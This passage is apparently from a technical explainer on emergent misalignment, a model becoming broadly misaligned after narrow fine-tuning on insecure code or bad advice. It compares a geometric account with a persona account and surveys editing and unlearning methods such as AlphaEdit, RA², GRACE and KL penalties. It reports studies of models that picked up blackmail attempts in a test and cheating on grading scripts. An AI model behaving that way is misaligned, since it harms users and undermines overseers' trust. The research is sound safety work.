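| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code was closer to the toxic features than secure code was, and it caused more misalignment. Within the Gemma family, models with higher similarity between insecure code and the toxic features also gave more misaligned answers. But this trend is based on three models that differ in size, and size could affect both similarity and misalignment. The trend also applies only to code. After training on each of the three kinds of bad advice, Gemma-2 9B gave more misaligned answers (503 to 546) than the 2B model (297 to 419).

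The trend does not hold across model families. Llama has by far the highest similarity but gave about a third as many misaligned answers as Gemma-2 2B. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a slightly lower similarity than Gemma-2 9B but gave more misaligned answers. Across all five models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.03. The autoencoders for the three families differ in size and design, so a cosine of 0.3 in Llama may not mean the same as 0.3 in Gemma. Either way, a developer could not use these similarities to tell which of two models from different families is more at risk.

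The secure-code results also fit the theory poorly. Secure code was no closer to the toxic features than expected by chance, yet training on it led Gemma-2 2B to give 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as insecure code did. Something other than overlap with toxic features must have caused most of those answers, perhaps general damage to a small model.

### Removing the examples closest to toxic features

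Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the geometry could help prevent misalignment. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose hidden states lay closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower perplexity on insecure code means the model learned it better.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
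|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a judge model | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Filtering by closeness reduced misaligned answers by 34.5 percent. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced them from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them only to 53.

The filter may have worked by removing most of the insecure examples, which would reduce misalignment under any theory. The perplexities count somewhat against this. A model that had seen few insecure examples should predict insecure code worse than one trained on a random half, but the model trained on the filtered data predicted it slightly better. The filter may therefore have removed the more harmful examples. However, secure and insecure programs share most of their text, so perplexity is an imprecise measure of what the model learned about security.

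The advantage over the judge model is only two answers. The judge also had unsuitable instructions, which were to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore merely buggy or poorly written code, which includes much insecure code. A judge told to look for security flaws might have done better.

### The step that the derivation assumes

The derivation starts with a push along the insecure-code direction, which is easy to understand for coding prompts when the model is trained on code. The misaligned answers, however, were replies to prompts such as "hey I feel bored", and the derivation does not explain why training on code would also push the hidden states for those prompts in that direction. By the first-order rule, that depends on the gradients for the two kinds of prompt, which Minegishi and colleagues did not compare.

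*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' hidden states before and after fine-tuning, using 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training topic. In 33 narrowly trained models, including six with emergent misalignment, the average difference over the first few tokens of these texts revealed the training topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding it to the model's hidden states made the model bring up risky investments when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

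Narrow training can thus produce nearly the same push in every context, as the derivation requires. This seems to happen because all the training examples share one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the push, but sometimes made the model learn its intended lesson less well.

A second gap lies between a feature's activation and the model's behavior. The autoencoders for Gemma set a feature's activation to zero until it passes a threshold, so a small leak from a neighboring direction may leave the feature at zero. The leak may also have no effect on later layers. During fine-tuning of Gemma-2 2B, the hidden states moved toward both the insecure and the toxic features while misaligned answers became more frequent. Minegishi and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not test whether changing the distance between features would change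 misalignment.

### Learning a character or a general rule

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers, including malicious ones. An assistant that inserts security holes into code without telling the user behaves like a malicious character. Training can therefore make such code more likely by making the model more likely to play that character, which also affects its answers to other questions.

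In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) support this account by using sparse autoencoders to compare models' hidden states before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that represent misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly, and its activity predicted whether a model would become misaligned. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise conclude from neuron-by-neuron comparisons that fine-tuning reuses functions the model learned in pretraining.

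The model may also learn a general rule that has little to do with character. Betley and colleagues later trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a recent invention. They call such results weird generalization. "Answer as if it were the nineteenth century" is a broader rule than the training data requires, but it accounts for all the bird names. OpenAI's goblins might be another case, if the reward taught a generally playful style.

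### Where the accounts disagree

A toxic feature becomes more active under both accounts, so finding one doesn't show which account is right. In the derivation by Minegishi and colleagues, the feature rises because its direction overlaps with that of insecure code, whether or not it helps the model write such code. On the persona account, it rises because it makes the training answers more likely. If the two directions were perpendicular, overlap would produce no increase, but a persona feature would still rise as long as it helped predict the answers. An experimenter could test whether the toxic feature helps by holding it at its original level throughout fine-tuning. If the model then learned insecure code more slowly, the feature must have been helping.

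The accounts also differ about which outputs should change most. If a change spreads in proportion to overlap, training on old bird names should affect other statements about birds more than statements about inventions. If the model instead learns a general rule about the date, training should affect any answer that depends on the date, even one unrelated to birds. These predictions are hard to test separately because things that often appear together in text also tend to have similar directions. Old bird names appear in nineteenth-century books, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code often appears near abusive language in online forums.

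Changing the reason for a behavior, but not the behavior itself, separates the accounts better. In their original study, Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and this model did not become misaligned. The persona account predicts this result, because a teacher who writes insecure code on request is not malicious. The geometric account is also consistent with it, because a model that has just read a request for insecure code already assigns a high probability to such code, so training needs to change the model less.

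In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to explain with the geometric account. They trained a small model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, all with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, no more often than a model without this training. When they mixed the same kind of examples with four times as many honest ones under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16 percent under the cheating prompt and didn't change under the ordinary one.

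Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the cheating examples alone, the prompt and the task always appear together, so training links the bad behavior to the task. The honest examples have similar tasks without the special prompt, so adding them makes training link the bad behavior to the prompt. The honest examples were presumably no closer to toxic features than the cheating ones, yet adding them increased misalignment. Scoring each example by its distance from toxic features cannot predict this increase, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset.

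The persona account does not fully explain how behaviors spread through training data either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviors that Google's Gemini models had picked up from examples written by an earlier "teacher" model. One was a tendency to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, leaving the prompts out of the training data did not remove the behavior, but replacing the teacher's answers with another model's did. Engels and Nanda consider seven explanations for why filtering works so poorly, and persona selection is only one of them. They still don't know which examples, or which properties of those examples, transmit the behavior.

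### How much of the overlap is superposition?

The title of Minegishi and colleagues' paper attributes the spread to superposition, the crowding of features. In late 2026, several researchers argued that models mix unrelated concepts much less than most of the field had believed.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata examined neurons, the individual entries of the long vector inside a feed-forward part. An earlier study had scored the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the modern Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These percentages depend on the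 threshold for weak activations, and Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that starts with one use takes on neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

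Other work supports the claim that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Changing that neuron to correct a fact about the Gospel could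 affect answers about the program.

Researchers still dispute how far these findings generalize. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that their sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping only the most active 7.8 percent of neurons in the parts the model selects for each token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. To stay within the same limit on added loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. The largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

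Even if neurons were free of superposition, features could still overlap in the hidden states, where Minegishi and colleagues measured overlap. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, and a model has far more neurons across its layers than its hidden states have dimensions, so those vectors cannot all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the hidden states passed between layers, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

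The size of the overlap suggests that the spread from code to toxicity comes mainly from what the model learned about how the two relate, rather than from lack of space. In Gemma-2 2B, crowding forces cosines of only about 0.02, a tenth of the measured similarity between insecure code and toxic features, so the rest must be learned. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly found that overlaps between word directions follow human associations. If Cammarata is right, edits should rarely disturb unrelated knowledge through crowding, but they should still spread to related knowledge, because related concepts share neurons. This makes the two accounts of emergent misalignment more compatible, since a feature that insecure code and malicious answers share because both are harmful could be both an overlapping direction and part of a persona.

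Another objection is to the assumption that each direction has one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that produced four different behaviors when added to a model's hidden states at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors that each produced one behavior produced a third, unrelated behavior when added together. Hewitt designed the vectors for these effects, so ordinary fine-tuning may seldom find similar ones. But they show that a larger push along a direction can produce a different behavior rather than more of the same one. In that case, the model's behavior could not be predicted from the inner product with a toxic feature.

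## Ways to keep a correction narrow, and what each costs

Some methods protect neighboring outputs while the model trains, some restrict how the weights change, and others leave the weights alone and store the correction separately. Developers can also filter the training data beforehand, by CHES score or by closeness to toxic features. Most of these methods reduce spillover but also weaken the edit or keep it from generalizing as far as intended.

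### Sampling the target's neighbors more often

Because randomly chosen retained examples do little to protect the target's neighbors, adaptive neighborhood sampling, part of the KARU method by Xu and colleagues, trains more often on retained examples near the forget set. Before training, it ranks all $N$ retained examples by how close their hidden states are to the forget set. The example at rank $\rho$ gets the sampling weight

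$$w = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\rho}{\alpha N}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of examples to favor and $\beta$ is the largest extra weight. With 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 4$, the closest example has a weight of about 5, the 100th has 3, and every example from the 200th on has 1.

Xu and colleagues tested the sampling by adding it to the other parts of KARU on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, the score on neighboring knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 and from 65.3 to 71.1, respectively. The original model scored 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the points lost to unlearning.

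The average score on the targeted knowledge hardly changed, but the score on adversarial prompts designed to draw out the forgotten knowledge, where lower is better, rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 with GRPO. The first-order rule may explain the increase. If a retained example has a gradient similar to that of the forget set, training on it also restores some of the forgotten knowledge.

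### Moving forgotten text toward retained text

RMU moves the hidden states of forget text toward a random point. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, choose the destination more carefully. Their method works as follows:

1. It collects hidden states from retained text and picks 5,000 widely spread ones as anchors.
2. For each token of forget text, it finds the three anchors closest to the token's hidden state.
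3. Training moves the hidden state toward those anchors, with more weight on the closer ones.
4. At a higher layer, training holds the hidden states for retained text at their original values.

The effect on harmless questions was tested by adding hazardous material to prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Original | RMU | RA² |
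|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (lower is better) | 63.7 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| MMLU with hazardous content inserted | 61.1 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| MMLU after a hazardous question | 55.9 | 29.5 | 42.2 |

The two methods score about the same on hazardous biology and ordinary MMLU questions. But when an ordinary question followed a hazardous one, the RMU model scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In one example, it correctly named chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity.

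Training that moved hidden states away from the anchors instead of toward them caused the same amount of forgetting, but lowered accuracy after a hazardous question from 43.0 to 24.0 percent. Where the hidden states move therefore matters as well as how far. Preserving this accuracy still conflicts somewhat with forgetting. When Ling and colleagues kept the anchors fixed during training, accuracy after a hazardous question rose to 49.5 percent, but accuracy on hazardous biology also rose, to 41.2 percent.

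RA² took about five minutes to train on Zephyr, versus just over a minute and a half for RMU. RA²'s benefit was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one fell from 73.0 percent to 50.6 percent with RA² and 44.5 percent with RMU. These tests put harmless questions next to hazardous text and do not cover questions about neighboring subjects such as vaccines, which RippleBench measures.

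### Penalizing changes in the model's answers

A developer can also penalize changes in the model's predictions on a protected set of prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Unlike a penalty on distance from the original weights, a KL penalty can change the direction of a training step, because it penalizes only weight changes that alter those predictions.

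In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this penalty with six other methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine, using about 300 examples of good behavior. Mixing these examples into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight helped confine the bad behavior, but the model then learned the medical behavior less well. The KL penalty and a version of DPO gave the best combinations of confinement and medical learning, though neither removed the trade-off.

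The KL penalty may work better than mixing because its target is the model's own original distribution, so it has no effect until the protected answers start to change. Ordinary training on the mixed-in examples keeps moving the model toward their exact wording, which it can memorize without generalizing to other prompts.

Protection also depends on which examples the developer chooses. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model learned to agree with incorrect answers too. On greatest-common-divisor questions, examples of the assistant correcting users prevented this only when they involved the same kind of problem, and corrections about capital cities did not help.

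In a simpler test with a pair of opposites, the researchers taught Gemma to assign a color to a point using a rule that depended on a trigger word. When they then changed the colors for positive emotions such as "happy", accuracy on every other category dropped to zero. Adding training examples with a single random string, such as "kf4w6ec", restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Objects, foods, actions and animals needed more examples. Negative emotions such as "sad" recovered most slowly, as expected if opposites have similar vectors. However, the comparison with random strings is imperfect because the random strings had followed a different color rule from the start.

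### Projecting the edit away from other facts

AlphaEdit, introduced by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricts the weight change itself. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to preserve, so that $WK_0$ contains their values. A projection matrix $P$ removes the part of any vector that lies in the span of those keys, which means that $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form $\Delta P$. The new values of the preserved keys are then

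$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta (PK_0) = WK_0$$

They don't move, whatever $\Delta$ is. The edited key $k_*$ can receive its new value only through $Pk_*$, the part of it outside the span. With the smallest weight change that makes the full edit, the share that reaches another key $k$ is

$$\frac{Pk_* \cdot Pk}{\lVert Pk_* \rVert^2}$$

In this example, the edited key is again (0.8, 0.6), and the developer wants to preserve the key (1, 0). A paraphrase of the edited fact has the key (0.96, 0.28), and a subject the developer did not think to protect has the key (0, 1).

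| Key | Share of the edit without projection | Share with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved fact (1, 0) | 80% | 0% |
| Paraphrase (0.96, 0.28) | 94% | 47% |
| Unprotected subject (0, 1) | 60% | 167% |

The projection protects the preserved fact completely, but it halves the effect on the paraphrase and nearly triples the effect on the unprotected subject.

These drawbacks grow as the edited key moves closer to the span. If the key has length 1 and its component in the span has length $c$, the weight change must be $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as it would be without projection. That factor is 1.67 in the example, where $c = 0.8$, and about 7 when $c = 0.99$. No weight change works when $c = 1$.

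AlphaEdit also penalizes large weight changes, so in practice the edit falls short instead. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, a single edit achieves only

$$\frac{1-c^2}{1-c^2+\lambda}$$

of the intended change in value. For $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 78 percent at $c = 0.8$ and 17 percent at $c = 0.99$. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise warns that projection can weaken edits whose keys share a lot with the preserved ones.

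### What the projection does in practice

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. With their method, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 98.9 percent of the edited prompts and 94.2 percent of paraphrases, compared with about 65 percent of each for MEMIT. But the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer was still more probable fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent with their method, and to 51.6 percent with MEMIT.

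Many neighbors changed, although the derivation implies no change for preserved keys. One reason is that the preserved keys come from a sample of 100,000 facts, which may not include the tested neighbors. Another is that the projection is only approximate. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the sampled keys usually span the whole space, which leaves no direction free for an edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the sampled keys have little weight along it, so each edit slightly disturbs the preserved facts. Liu and colleagues found that this disturbance grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

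Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that the projection has little effect at its usual setting. In Llama 3 it removes only a few dozen directions, and switching it off hardly changed the results. The penalty on large weight changes mattered much more. When they made the projection stricter, neighboring facts were better preserved, but the edits failed much more often, on both the original prompts and paraphrases. The removed directions evidently also carried information the edits needed.

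Their own method drops the projection and instead penalizes changes to weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. In their tests on Llama 3, both scores rose slightly, from 73.3 to 75.7 percent on neighbors and from 90.2 to 90.9 percent on paraphrases.

AlphaEdit also degrades after several thousand edits and works poorly on some models. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, scores for edited facts, paraphrases and neighbors had all fallen to around 50 percent in four models, about what choosing randomly between the old and new answers would give. Two of these models partly recovered by 10,000 edits, for unknown reasons. The method also largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 2B, possibly because their layers are built differently.

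### Planning an edit together with its neighbors

AlphaEdit protects a general sample of facts, whereas joint neighborhood optimization, by Huang and colleagues, looks at the facts around each edit. It first lists related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then chooses new values for the edited fact and all the related facts that should change, by minimizing a sum of three terms:

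- The first is small when each value produces the right answer.
- The second penalizes large changes in value, with up to twice the weight for a fact whose key closely matches that of a fact to preserve.
- The third penalizes differences between the new values of facts with similar keys, because one weight matrix can't easily turn similar keys into very different values.

If the chosen values still don't produce the right answers, the method rejects the edit. Otherwise it changes the weights with AlphaEdit's projection. The table compares the two methods on 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, with the same neighboring facts given to both.

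| Question | AlphaEdit | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| Logical consequences | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 43.2 | 58.2 |
| Other names for the subject | 62.6 | 73.3 |
| Other facts about the subject | 55.7 | 72.4 |
| Other correct answers to the same question | 41.4 | 63.8 |

Wanted generalization improved and spillover fell, so improving one does not always worsen the other. Removing the second term lowered the score on other facts about the subject from 72.4 to 56.1, and removing the third lowered the score on logical consequences from 72.1 to 61.2.

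The main drawback is that the method rejected 3.7 percent of the requested edits. When it had to make every edit, it succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edited facts, but the other scores fell by about six points. It also needs a correct list of neighbors for every edit. In an audit of 600 automatically generated lists, about 90 percent contained no errors or conflicts. The gain was smaller for facts about other subjects. On CounterFact, the model still gave its old answer for 76.6 percent of those facts, compared with 75.0 percent for the best competing method.

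### Training only some of the layers

A cruder restriction is to train only part of the network. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B invented words for existing concepts. Training only the early layers taught the words almost as well as training all of them (97.2 against 99.7 percent). The model was also better at not applying a new word where it didn't belong (68.0 percent correct against 39.7), but its accuracy in new kinds of context fell from 84.9 to about 41 percent.

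Teaching the model new facts involved a similar trade-off. Training only the late layers improved the model's restraint by 24 points, but the model learned the facts only 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent when every layer was trained. Training only a few layers may therefore keep an edit narrow partly because it makes the edit weak.

### Storing the correction outside the weights

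Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each correction separately. GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues proposed in 2023, saves the hidden state for the edited prompt at one layer, a replacement for that layer's output, and a radius. When a later prompt produces a hidden state within that radius of the saved one, GRACE inserts the replacement. All other prompts run through the original model, so the correction cannot affect them.

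A radius works only if prompts that are closer in meaning also have closer hidden states. Suppose the stored prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the style of" shares almost all its words, and its hidden state might lie at a distance of 0.2. The paraphrase "Where would a tourist find Gustave Eiffel's famous tower?" might lie at 0.5. A radius of 0.1 then triggers the edit for neither prompt, a radius of 0.3 triggers it only for the prompt about style, and a radius of 0.6 triggers it for both. No radius includes the paraphrase and excludes the prompt about style.

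*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) calls this problem lexical bias, which fits Ait Hou and Hwa's evidence that shared spelling can matter more than shared meaning. Its remedy, PENME, trains a small extra network that maps hidden states into a new space. The training moves paraphrases closer to the edited prompt and moves unrelated prompts with similar wording farther away. PENME scored above 0.90 for both generalization and locality on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and above 0.80 for both on the harder CounterFact. The drawback is the extra training, which needs examples of both kinds of prompt. The paper leaves for future work whether the network can learn new edits one at a time.

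Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on Llama 3, and GRACE had the best score on neighboring facts (78.1 percent) but the worst on the edits themselves (21.8 percent). The low score may partly reflect how the test ran GRACE, since a stored edit should at least apply to its own prompt. Even a well-chosen radius would not extend an edit to the facts that logically follow from it. A question about which country the tower is in would get the old answer if it fell outside the radius, and a replacement designed to produce "Rome" if it fell inside.

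### Removing an unwanted direction during fine-tuning

When a developer knows which feature should not change, concept ablation fine-tuning can remove it from the hidden states during training. If $d$ is the feature's direction, with length 1, the software replaces each hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

During training, the developer removes the feature's direction $d$ from the hidden state $h$. Later layers then receive no information along $d$, so moving $h$ along $d$ cannot reduce the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is perpendicular to $d$. For a weight matrix that writes directly to the hidden state, a gradient step changes the output only along this gradient, so it can't strengthen the feature for any input. After training, the developer stops removing $d$.

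In the earlier example, the insecure-code and toxic-language directions had a cosine of 0.2. Removing the toxic part of a push along the insecure-code direction leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2}$, or 98 percent, of its length, so on the geometric account the protection barely weakens the edit. If the cosine were 0.9, only 44 percent would remain. The protection could weaken the edit more on the persona account, because the model would lose a feature that helps it predict the training answers. Changes in earlier layers can also still move the hidden state along $d$ indirectly, and later layers can rebuild the feature from other information. The developer also has to identify the right direction first.

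Gradient projection applies the same idea to weights. It subtracts from each training gradient the part that lies along the gradient for protected examples. In the two-weight model, raising the output for (1, 0) by 1 while protecting (0.8, 0.6) requires the longer step described earlier. The output for a paraphrase at (0.96, 0.28) then rises by 0.59, compared with 0.96 without the protection.

In Azarbal and colleagues' comparison, gradient projection gave the best balance between mathematical skill and avoiding false agreement, but they ran each method only six times and the results varied widely between runs.

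### Why the trade-off keeps returning

A paraphrase and a neighboring fact both respond to an edit because they share something with the target. If their gradients are not parallel, some weight change moves the paraphrase and leaves the neighbor alone. This change is at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as the shortest change that moves the paraphrase by the same amount without regard to the neighbor, where $c$ is the cosine between the two gradients. The minimum increase in length is 15 percent at a cosine of 0.5, but at 0.99 the change must be about seven times as long. A longer change can disturb more of the outputs that the edit doesn't explicitly protect.

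The vectors don't mark which neighbors of an edit should change, so a general restriction, such as a stricter projection or a smaller radius, limits both wanted and unwanted changes. Huang and colleagues got more of the wanted changes and fewer of the unwanted ones by specifying for each edit which neighbors should change. PENME similarly needs labeled paraphrases and distractors. Separating the two kinds of change better therefore requires someone to supply knowledge about meaning.

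### Testing one correction

Suppose a model completes "On Venus, the Sun rises in the" with "east". The right answer is "west", because Venus spins in the opposite direction to Earth. The correction is a hard case for the geometry, since "east" and "west" appear in almost the same contexts. Before editing, the developer writes test questions of several kinds and decides what the answer to each should be:

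| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which way would you face on Venus to watch the dawn? | West | Yes |
| Synonym | On Venus, the Sun comes up over which horizon? | Western | Yes |
| Antonym | On Venus, the Sun sets in the | East | Yes |
| Negation | On Venus, the Sun does not rise in the | East | Yes |
| Consequence | Does Venus spin in the same direction as Earth? | No | If wrong before |
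| Same subject | Which planet is closer to the Sun, Venus or Earth? | Venus | No |
| Same syntax | On Mars, the Sun rises in the | East | No |
| Same word | New York is on which coast of the United States? | East | No |
| Near topic | Which planet has the shortest year? | Mercury | No |
| Distant topic | What is the capital of Peru? | Lima | No |

One question of each kind is too few. Ramnauth and Scassellati used 22 for each item they taught, including six in which the new knowledge should not apply. The test then has five steps:

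1. **Set some questions aside.** Questions that the developer uses as retained examples can't also serve as the test, because training can repair them and leave similar questions damaged.
2. **Record the original model's behavior.** For each question, this means saving the answer and the probabilities of the right answer and its main rival. A question that should not change is useful only if the model already answers it correctly.
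3. **Make the edit and ask everything again**, with the same settings.
4. **Make a comparison edit.** On a fresh copy of the model, the developer corrects an unrelated fact by the same method. If the Mars questions suffer equally, the method is causing general damage, and closeness to Venus is not the reason.
5. **Measure the size of each change as well as the number of wrong answers.**

The last step catches damage that a pass-or-fail test would miss, as in the earlier Louvre example. Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "east" on the Venus question from 75 to 4 percent and raises "west" from 20 to 95 percent. On the Mars question, "east" falls from 90 to 55 percent and "west" rises from 5 to 40 percent. The Mars answer is still right, but the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities has shifted by 2.6, which is 57 percent of the 4.5 shift for Venus.

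The pattern of errors can suggest a remedy. If answers about Mars and other planets shift but answers about New York do not, the developer can add questions about sunrise on other planets to the retained examples. If "west" becomes more likely everywhere, the edit has probably promoted the word itself. If the model answers "west" for both sunrise and sunset on Venus, it has learned to associate Venus with the word "west", and the training data needs examples of both. After each change, the developer repeats the test at several edit strengths, because a remedy may seem to reduce spillover when it has only weakened the edit.

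The developer should also have the model write a few paragraphs about Venus. Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit produced incoherent text even when their scores on edited facts, paraphrases and neighbors matched the published ones. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence.
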